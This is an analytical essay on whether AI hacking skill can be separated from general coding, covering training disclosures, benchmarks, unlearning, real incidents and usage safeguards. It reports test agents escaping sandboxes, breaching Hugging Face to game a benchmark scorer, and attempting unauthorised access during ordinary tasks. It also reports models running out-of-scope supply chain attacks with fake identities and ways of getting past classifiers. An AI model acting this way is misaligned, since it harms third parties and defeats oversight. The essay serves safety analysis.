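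Anthropic has worded its denials differently for different models. It says Sonnet 5 was not "optimized for cyber capabilities", which describes the company's aims and would permit a fair amount of security training. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), it goes further, saying it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. This second statement describes what went into the training, so it could in principle be checked against the list of training exercises. It still doesn't cover security writing in the pretraining data or security practice included by accident.

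Outsiders can't check this from what Anthropic publishes. For Mythos Preview, the company says it removed duplicates, filtered the data with classifiers, and used a web crawler that avoids pages behind a login. These details don't show how much of the data concerned security or whether the filters removed any of it. Anthropic describes the data for Opus 5 in almost the same words, and the two descriptions could read the same even if one model had been given thousands of hacking exercises and the other none. Its public summary for a later model, Sonnet 5.5, is even vaguer and refers to "large, diverse datasets". The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reasonably lists Opus 5's training data and methods as undisclosed, but it also repeats as fact that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training.

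Some evidence supports the other half of Anthropic's explanation, that Mythos Preview's general abilities improved sharply. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's general index and reports that the trend steepens at this model. How much it steepens varies a good deal with the choice of data and method.

### Opus 5: a model kept away from hacking exercises

Opus 5 is close to the Coder model in the ideal experiment. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the company made Opus 5 much better at programming than Opus 4.8 and trained neither on hacking exercises. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. The table shows how the models did on hacking tests that Anthropic ran with their safeguards off. Mythos 5, the company's stronger hacking model, is included for comparison.

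| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts that gained at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

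(The OSS-Fuzz test here covers about 830 entry points, not the 7,000 of the earlier version. Anthropic used nine of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, so its percentages differ from Irregular's for the same models.)

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best evidence yet for the sufficiency claim. Opus 5 caused crashes on twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8 and produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2. It is therefore good at exploitation as well as discovery, even though exploit development has less in common with ordinary programming.

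Memory may explain part of this gain. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, and by then Mozilla had patched the Firefox flaws and people had published exploits for some of the ExploitBench flaws. Memory is less likely to explain the OSS-Fuzz result, where discovery also doubled, because the model has to find a flaw in a fully patched program. The larger weakness is that this evidence relies on Anthropic's own account of the training. Anthropic itself says only that Opus 5's cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvements.

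Opus 5 seems to be about as good a programmer as Mythos 5, and the two are nearly equal at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 is much better at exploiting them. On CursorBench, another coding test, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Frontier-Bench is a poor guide to their relative programming ability, because Fable 5's safety classifiers hand some tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that classifier interventions on that test fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5.

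In the Firefox test, the models differ most at the last stage. Among attempts that gained at least partial control of the program, Opus 4.8 finished the exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%. If only programming skill mattered, two models that program about equally well should finish about equally often.

What the gap measures depends on whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on hacking exercises. If it did, the gap is a rough estimate of what those exercises add to a model that already programs well, and they matter mainly for exploitation. If it did not, some other general difference must be responsible, such as a larger network that retains more of its training text about memory defences.

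Opus 5's weakness relative to Mythos 5 looks fairly specific to writing exploits, which makes special practice or special knowledge a somewhat more likely explanation. On ExploitGym, according to thezvi, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours, which could mean that Mythos 5 is generally better at using a long attempt. But AISI found the two similarly capable on its simulated networks, which also demand long, sustained work. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, although it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. If Opus 5 were generally worse at sustained work, it should have done worse on these networks.

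The Firefox figures may also exaggerate the gap. Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes on this test used the same two flaws. The older Sonnet 4.6 apparently also identified those flaws as promising but couldn't make use of them, and it did better when the testers removed them. If Mythos 5 relies on the same two flaws, most of its lead could come from exploiting them reliably. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws, Opus 5 wrote three quarters as many exploits as Mythos 5. The lead seems real, though, since the later Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the tests Anthropic reports.

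### Adding security training on purpose

Some developers train general models further on security. If this made a model much better at security without changing its programming ability, the two skills would look at least partly independent.

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning is a small open-weight model of this kind. Cisco had already continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, on 8 billion tokens of security text. Yang and colleagues then trained the resulting model on about two million worked examples, of which over a quarter concerned security and about a third were mathematics and coding problems. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote five answers to each question and a program marked each one right or wrong.

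The resulting model performs well on security tests for its size. It scored 75.3% on matching descriptions of known flaws to the right category, better than every other model in the comparison, including far larger commercial ones. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, it scored 69.1%, compared with 69.2% for a Llama model nine times as large. It was comparable to Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on most general tests, which included short programming problems.

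So a developer can add a lot of security knowledge without obviously harming the rest of a model. But the security tests are quizzes and classification exercises, and a model can name the category of a flaw without being able to find or exploit one. The programming result is also hard to interpret, because the training included coding problems that may have repaired any damage from the security text. Meta's assistant also went through a different post-training process, so the two models differ in much more than security.

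Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that security needs specialised models. They work at SuperIntel, which built two of the eight models they tested, so they have an interest in this conclusion. SuperIntel built both from an open model with 80 billion parameters, training one on examples of attacks and the other on examples of defence, such as sorting reports and writing patches.

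In one test, each model judged whether single functions were vulnerable. The specialised defence model scored highest, with 0.873 on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms. The best general model, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, scored 0.833. The published rates imply a test of 78 vulnerable functions and 72 safe ones. The defence model wrongly flagged 7 of the safe functions and missed 12 of the vulnerable ones, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 31 and missed 6.

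A large part of the difference therefore comes from SuperIntel's training its model to call a function safe when in doubt, which reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. The higher combined score suggests that the model's judgement also improved somewhat, but the difference is only a handful of answers out of 150 functions.

The other test used five web applications with 118 known flaws, and the models couldn't see the source code. General models found 4% to 8% of the flaws when given only a short instruction, and 10% to 19% with professional testing tools. Detection rose above 50% when Dahiya and colleagues used a model in agents that follow a professional tester's method step by step, but they report that figure by family of flaw, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

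Training did not cause this increase. The same agents also run with Claude and Gemini, and Dahiya and colleagues name method as the main factor. The result suggests that general models lacked a systematic way of testing websites, which is expertise that ordinary programming doesn't teach. It also shows that a scaffold can supply that expertise, so a developer who leaves it out of training may not keep it from a determined user. The general models' low scores also need careful interpretation, because GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three runs out of five.

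Measuring the effect of the security training would require testing the 80-billion-parameter model on both hacking and coding, before and after that training. Comparing it with other companies' models can't isolate that effect.

### Opus 4.7: an attempt to weaken hacking alone

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than the model's other abilities. If the inseparability claim is correct, this can't be done without harming coding ability.

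The announcement gives no method or measured effect, but it does report that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. After reading the longer system card, thezvi judged in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at cyber.

If that reading is right, Opus 4.7 improved at coding but not at hacking, which is roughly what we would expect from a partly successful attempt to reduce its hacking ability. Opus 5 improved a great deal at both when Anthropic merely avoided cyber tasks in training. But Opus 4.7's hacking ability might have stayed the same for other reasons, such as a smaller general improvement. Measuring the effect of the reduction would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a second version trained without it.

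Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. The security blogger jcmunera calls this gap intentional. Some of it would have existed anyway, because Opus 4.7 is a weaker model overall, scoring 154.1 on Anthropic's internal index against 158.3 for Mythos Preview. The CyberGym scores can't show how much of the gap came from deliberately reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capability and how much came from this overall difference.

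### Filtering the data and unlearning

A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill can act before training, by filtering the data, or after it. To filter the data, the developer defines the unwanted material, searches the training text for words that tend to appear in it, and runs a classifier on each document the search finds. The developer replaces the documents the classifier flags with other text and trains the model from scratch on the resulting data. The developer then tests whether the model lacks the knowledge, whether its other abilities have suffered, and how easily further training restores the knowledge.

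Unlearning acts on a finished model. The developer collects a "forget" set, with text about the dangerous subject, and a "retain" set, with text about everything the model should still know. One common method works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that represent a passage as the model processes it. For a forget passage, training pushes those numbers towards a meaningless random pattern. For a retain passage, it holds them close to what they were. The quantity that training tries to make small is:

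loss = |h(forget) − r|² + α × |h(retain) − h₀(retain)|²

Here h is the activation in the model being changed, h₀ is the activation in the original model, r is the random pattern, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the method lowered the score on the cybersecurity questions from 44% to about 28%; guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%.

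By current standards, this is weak evidence that developers can separate hacking skill from general ability, though it looked good at the time. A small model from 2024 had very little hacking skill to lose, the cyber questions tested knowledge rather than practical skill, and a general knowledge quiz barely tests the ability to write software. The comparison that matters is between exploit writing and serious programming, and it requires much stronger models.

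The equation also suggests why cyber should be a hard case. Training can easily scramble the model's activations on a passage about viruses while preserving those on a passage about accounting, because the model represents the two very differently. But a passage about exploiting an unchecked length and a passage about fixing one may have very similar activations. If so, the two halves of the loss pull those activations in opposite directions, and the developer has to accept either less forgetting or weaker coding ability.

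### Why biology may be easier

The most encouraging results come from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning when trained on as much as 300 million tokens of the filtered material, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training could withstand.

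It makes sense that this worked, because making a pathogen more dangerous requires particular facts about particular organisms, and a model rarely needs those facts to write a program or summarise a contract. Hacking requires a mix of knowledge and skills, and ordinary programming uses some of them much more than others.

| What hacking draws on | Use in ordinary programming | Likely result of removing it |
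|---|---|---|
| Noticing a missing check or a broken assumption | Constant | Worse debugging and code review |
| Knowing how memory and operating systems work | Frequent in some fields | Worse low-level software |
| Knowing published ways to defeat particular defences | Rare | Mainly worse exploit writing |
| Remembering individual old flaws | Rare | Little change on new flaws |

On this view, discovering vulnerabilities depends more on skills shared with coding, while developing exploits depends more on facts that can be removed. Removing discovery would probably reduce coding ability a lot, but a developer might be able to weaken exploit development with a tolerable loss. Opus 5 roughly fits this pattern, since it is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at discovery and clearly worse at exploitation. This is suggestive at most, because Anthropic says only that it avoided hacking exercises, and Opus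 5's training data may have included as much about exploits as any other model's.

Even specialised knowledge may be hard to keep from a model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A hacking agent often has tools that can fetch documentation, patches and public accounts of earlier attacks, so it can look up much of what the filter removed. Dahiya and colleagues' scaffold shows how much a model can gain from outside help, in this case a professional tester's method.

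A capable agent can also rediscover a missing technique by experiment. It can try hundreds of variations on a method for controlling memory in an afternoon and see immediately which ones work, whereas establishing a missing fact about a pathogen may take a laboratory and weeks of work. The same quick feedback would help anyone retraining a filtered open-weight model.

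## What general-purpose agents have done outside the laboratory

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tests on targets that the testers chose or built. Real networks have users, security staff and software neglected for years, so a skill that works in a test might fail on them. Reports of real intrusions can show whether it works there, but they are a poor guide to how often agents break in, because investigators can only write up the attacks that somebody noticed. The reports also rarely show which part of a model's training produced the skill.

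Some of these reports describe people who deliberately used agents to attack, while others describe agents that broke into real systems during a task that didn't call for it. Both kinds provide evidence of what agents can do, but only the second shows how they behave when nobody wants an attack.

### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that ran on its commercial coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

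Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

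The estimate is based on the pace, number and pattern of requests, so it measures who did most of the work rather than who supplied most of the skill. Choosing a worthwhile target, for example, takes skill but few requests. The operators had also built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and tracked progress, which may have done much of the planning for Claude.

The framework relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. The campaign depended on running these tools, reading their output, testing stolen passwords, querying databases and keeping notes, most of which a system administrator does every day. Five months later, Claude Opus 4.6 could still hardly ever turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit, so the campaign can't have depended on exploit writing that difficult. People made the decisions about risk, but much of the labour was routine and general agent skills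 were enough for it, even though long intrusions had looked like the part of hacking that shares least with ordinary software work.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may have become smaller, because outside developers later reported few false alarms from Mythos Preview.

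### Ready-made frameworks and cheap models

A year later, attackers no longer had to build such a framework themselves. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has recorded a rise in attacks with autonomous tools since September 2026, and some of these attacks led to intrusions or disrupted services. The tools are offensive agent frameworks, which coordinate several agents and were originally meant for authorised security testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers often combine them with open models or with access from illegal resellers.

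ARTEX, the best documented of these frameworks, appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and the FBI says attackers have used it since at least August. It has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the user picks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the most common choice on the attackers' installations the FBI examined was DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and capable enough, and which showed no observable guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing.

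The NCSC says that the agents in these attacks find default or leaked passwords, carelessly configured systems, and weak points in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The attacks don't exploit new vulnerabilities or known unpatched ones. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who expects many more incidents because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses at a much greater scale, not because AI has created new ways to attack.

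We can therefore learn little from these cases about vulnerability discovery in source code or about exploit development. They do show that patient, competent tool use does real damage, even with a cheap model. Filtering every exploit technique out of a model's training data would barely hinder an attack that consists of trying thousands of default passwords.

ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but the FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. An agent that is bad at hiding can still succeed if it finishes before defenders have time to respond.

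It is hard to tell here whether the skill comes from the model's general training, the methods built into the framework, or extra training by the attackers. Extra training is a real possibility, since the NCSC has seen Russian groups adapt and retrain open models.

A few of the reports do give some idea of success rates.

| Attack using ARTEX | Organisations or customers targeted | Known to be compromised |
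|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 | At least 9 |
| Customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier | More than 2,250 | At least 162 |

These counts come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, which credits them to Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Huntress. They suggest success against roughly one target in 20 and one in 14. Both rates are uncertain because some victims may not know they are victims. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to all 2,250 customers, while iAfrica says the attackers tried to gain that access.

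### What most criminals want from a coding model

Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports on a study presented by Ben Collier, a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, of crime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. Collier found that many aspiring criminals experimented with ChatGPT and Claude, but most lacked the basic technical skills to use them effectively for crime.

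Those who did get some use out of the tools mostly used them for work other than hacking. Collier says that most of the coding in cybercrime is the administration and basic engineering that any small startup needs. A criminal business has to run websites and organise data, and an ordinary coding model will help with both without anyone having to defeat its safeguards. General coding gains can therefore help attackers in a way that involves no offensive cyber capability, and restrictions aimed at hacking would not prevent this.

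The forums also advertised "dark AI" products, which their sellers described as models built or heavily retrained for crime. These products made little impact, but that is weak evidence that general training beats specialised training. The sellers may have misdescribed how they made them, and a lightly disguised commercial model would have looked much the same to a buyer.

Collier's account of unskilled users seems to conflict with the FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. His study ended about seven months before ARTEX appeared, which explains part of the difference. A framework supplies the method that the forum members lacked. Forum members may also be a poor sample of attackers, since skilled groups have little reason to discuss their tools with strangers.

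### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark, with their cyber safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in sealed environments and get the software packages they needed from an internal service.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from 8 July agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the package service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold material relevant to their tasks. They found login credentials of some Hugging Face users publicly visible online and combined these with flaws in the platform's own systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one small part of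 a server to having administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

This is much stronger evidence of capability than the attacks through ARTEX. Nobody planted the flaws or chose Hugging Face as a target, and at least one of the vulnerabilities was new. It shows that the skills work on a technology company's live systems. It doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise a hardened organisation, since it is one success and the agents also tried various other attacks that failed.

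About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They shared credentials and techniques that worked, so each new agent could start where others had left off. A single agent's benchmark score would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

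Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating why the agents did this, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In Hugging Face's slightly different account, the agents were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

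On either account, the agents broke in to get a better test score. What they did is better established than why they did it, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed and OpenAI had limited the inquiry to 7–13 July.

### An office task that led to an attempted break-in

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had been told to exploit software, though only inside a sealed environment, so the incident doesn't show that an agent fixing a website will start attacking other companies. OpenAI also describes two events from May that are closer to ordinary work.

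On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, so it couldn't do the task as OpenAI had set it. After reasoning at length, it tried to break through the package service to reach the files, and failed. Five days later, another agent needed a protein database it couldn't find, and it used a stranger's publicly exposed credential to search Hugging Face. Neither task involved security. Both agents tried unauthorised access after the permitted routes had failed, much as a programmer tries another fix when the last one didn't work.

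Both events happened during training, where rewarded shortcuts can give a model unplanned practice at hacking. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. If training rewarded the tasks they completed this way, some of the model's hacking skill may have come from breaking into a real system.

OpenAI says an internal research model carried out most of the July intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, also took part but did much less. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, "among other capabilities". The difference between the two models fits Anthropic's view that general gains in autonomy make a model better at hacking. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the models may have had different amounts of security training or run in different numbers of tests.

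### Other tests that reached real systems

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and a misconfiguration had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The breaches are further evidence that skills from prepared exercises work on real targets. They are weaker evidence that models will break out of containment, because the connection was already open.

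AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attack. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

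The instructions probably contributed. AISI had authorised attacks only on a simulated network, and the prompt named several systems as off limits. But AISI had also given the agents live internet access without explaining how they could use it, as OpenAI notes. The 8% rate therefore comes from a hacking test with an open internet connection and incomplete rules, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

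### Being able to hack and tending to hack

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is how likely it is to do something in a given situation, particularly when nobody has asked for it. An agent with considerable hacking skill may never use it without instructions, while a much weaker agent may repeatedly try to break in and fail.

In September 2026, AISI published the results of a simulation that tested how often models given a security test with a limited scope would carry out supply chain attacks on targets outside that scope. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. The cyber classifiers were off. Help Net Security reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

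GPT-5.5's zero clearly doesn't mean that it can't hack, since it had sometimes finished The Last Ones. The other two figures need more care, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and enough skill to finish:

chance of a completed attack = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in half of their runs, Astra would have succeeded in 58% of its attempts and Sol in 13%, and the whole gap would come from skill. If every attempt had succeeded, the gap would come entirely from how often each model attempted an attack. Both factors probably contributed. Astra is the better hacker, but AISI also found that it engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, which included deceiving developers with fake identities.

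Astra looks more cautious than the older models in some ways. It often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

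OpenAI, by contrast, says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about one flag for every 1,600 tasks with Astra and one for every 740 with Sol. The flags covered more than hacking, and Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

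Both results can be right. A security test gives an agent a reason to think about attacks, while most coding tasks don't, so a model may be safer than its predecessor in everyday work but more dangerous in a hacking exercise. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which is a problem for both developers and AISI. A single propensity figure therefore generalizes to other settings much less well than a capability score.

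Some general improvements may make an agent both more capable and more inclined to get around restrictions. Persistence, for example, helps an agent finish a long programming job, and it also makes the agent more likely to keep looking for a way round a blocked connection. A developer can try to train the agent to stop at that point and ask, but it will still have the skill to break in if a user tells it to.

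## Restrictions on what a model will do and for whom

A developer that can't remove hacking skill from a model can still control which requests the model answers and who can send them. Even if the skill can't be separated from coding ability inside the model, people use it through individual requests, and a request often shows what the user intends to do.

Suppose a web server has a memory flaw. The company that wrote the server asks a model to find and fix it. A tester working for the company asks for an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, and a thief asks for the same exploit. The model needs much the same understanding of memory in each case. The cases differ in the request (a patch or an exploit), the user, the target (the user's own server or someone else's) and the scale (one server or ten thousand).

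### Telling uses apart

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes and trains the safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5, its public model, to distinguish them. "Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

| Class | Examples | Policy for Fable 5 at its relaunch in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
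| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, moving between machines in a network | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, reading security logs | Allow |

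The high-risk class includes work that many security professionals do every day. According to Anthropic, the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

If exploit writing depends on the same reasoning as debugging, training a model to lose its exploit-writing skill weakens that reasoning for every programmer who uses the model. Restrictions on use avoid this problem. A classifier, for example, can block some of the requests that rely on this reasoning without weakening it. If it wrongly blocks a request, one user loses one answer, and the developer can adjust the classifier without retraining the model.

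Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, and Anthropic reports broadly comparable scores for the two wherever the classifiers don't intervene. So even if the inseparability claim is entirely true, Anthropic could still offer the public a model that is strong at programming but gives little extra help with attacks.

This argument assumes that someone can tell the uses apart with the evidence available at the time. One objection is that each step of an attack, viewed alone, looks like ordinary debugging. Programmers and attackers both read a function, run it on an odd input and ask why it crashed. A session that ends in an exploit may begin with a long series of requests in Anthropic's benign class.

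A test on ExploitBench, the benchmark of V8 flaws, partly supports both sides. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns of a possible 300. The model probably spent many of those turns on work a programmer might do, such as reading the patch. Because the hardest steps come last, a late block can still prevent the exploit, but the user keeps whatever the model has already worked out.

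Benchmarks also tend to state their purpose, while real attackers have good reason to hide theirs. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly documented flaws out of the next public model, Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Anthropic reports that four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical attacking steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

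The objection is right about single steps, but splitting up the task took skill and a lot of manual work, and the strong, restricted model did not do the most dangerous part. That is reassuring only while the second model is weak, because as other models improve, an attacker will need less from the restricted one to complete the task.

### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, which is part of post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Anthropic tested the result in Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as writing surveillance software, and 61 benign or dual-use ones, such as testing a website for flaws. It ran each request ten times without classifiers.

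| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with benign and dual-use requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 95.4% | 91.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |

Mythos 5 refused almost no legitimate requests, but it complied with about twice as many malicious ones as Mythos Preview did. In these three models, at least, fewer refusals of legitimate requests came with more help with malicious ones.

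Whether a model refuses also depends heavily on what the user says. A hired tester and a thief can both claim to have permission, and the model usually cannot check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The skill also remains in the model, so a user who is refused may get an answer by rewording the request.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

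A safety classifier adds a check that doesn't depend on the model refusing. Anthropic's check has two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activations as it works, screens all traffic. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. This probably saves money, because the probe uses activations the model has already computed and only some conversations need the slower check.

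The probe may face the same difficulty as unlearning, because exploiting a flaw and fixing it may produce very similar activations. The second stage can help by using the rest of the conversation. Anthropic also weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agentic tasks, because these make widespread abuse possible. Long tasks should also give the classifiers more evidence of what the user is trying to do.

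When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to the older Opus 4.8, while programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get an error message unless they have arranged a substitute. The classifiers therefore limit the public to roughly the hacking help it could already get from Opus 4.8.

They also make that limit hard to get around. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tries to talk a model into completing short hacking tasks and can start again after a block. With their standard safeguards on, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 57%, and Fable 5 completed 5%. AISI's testers had more success with Fable 5, getting it to answer single questions about attacks within hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got several steps of an attack from it, but they did not get it to complete long tasks reliably.

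Anthropic gets this robustness partly by blocking requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

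The security expert Katie Moussouris objected that the researchers had essentially asked the model to fix code (Willison, 2026). Coding models exist to fix bugs, and security flaws are among the most important bugs. A developer that blocks every request whose answer could reveal a flaw also blocks much ordinary bug fixing.

Other reports suggest that the safeguards substantially disrupted legitimate work. it-daily's *False Positives* describes Fable 5 blocking requests, or handing them to the older model, because project files contained words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook". Programmers use "unsafe" and "hook" in ways unrelated to attacks. Anthropic acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards were too broad.

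Anthropic changed the rule for vulnerability discovery with Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5 was supposed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. This rule is awkward to apply because a classifier must judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, which is how companies usually distribute commercial software.

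Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Access to source code is therefore a rough substitute for knowing who the user is. It works well for a company's private code but poorly for open-source software, which anyone can download. The rule lets an attacker ask Fable 5.1 to search a public video library for flaws, as Carlini and colleagues did with FFmpeg. It also blocks honest researchers who examine commercial products without the makers' help.

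In line with the earlier comparison of hacking with programming, Anthropic now allows the part of hacking closest to code review but still blocks exploit development. It reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

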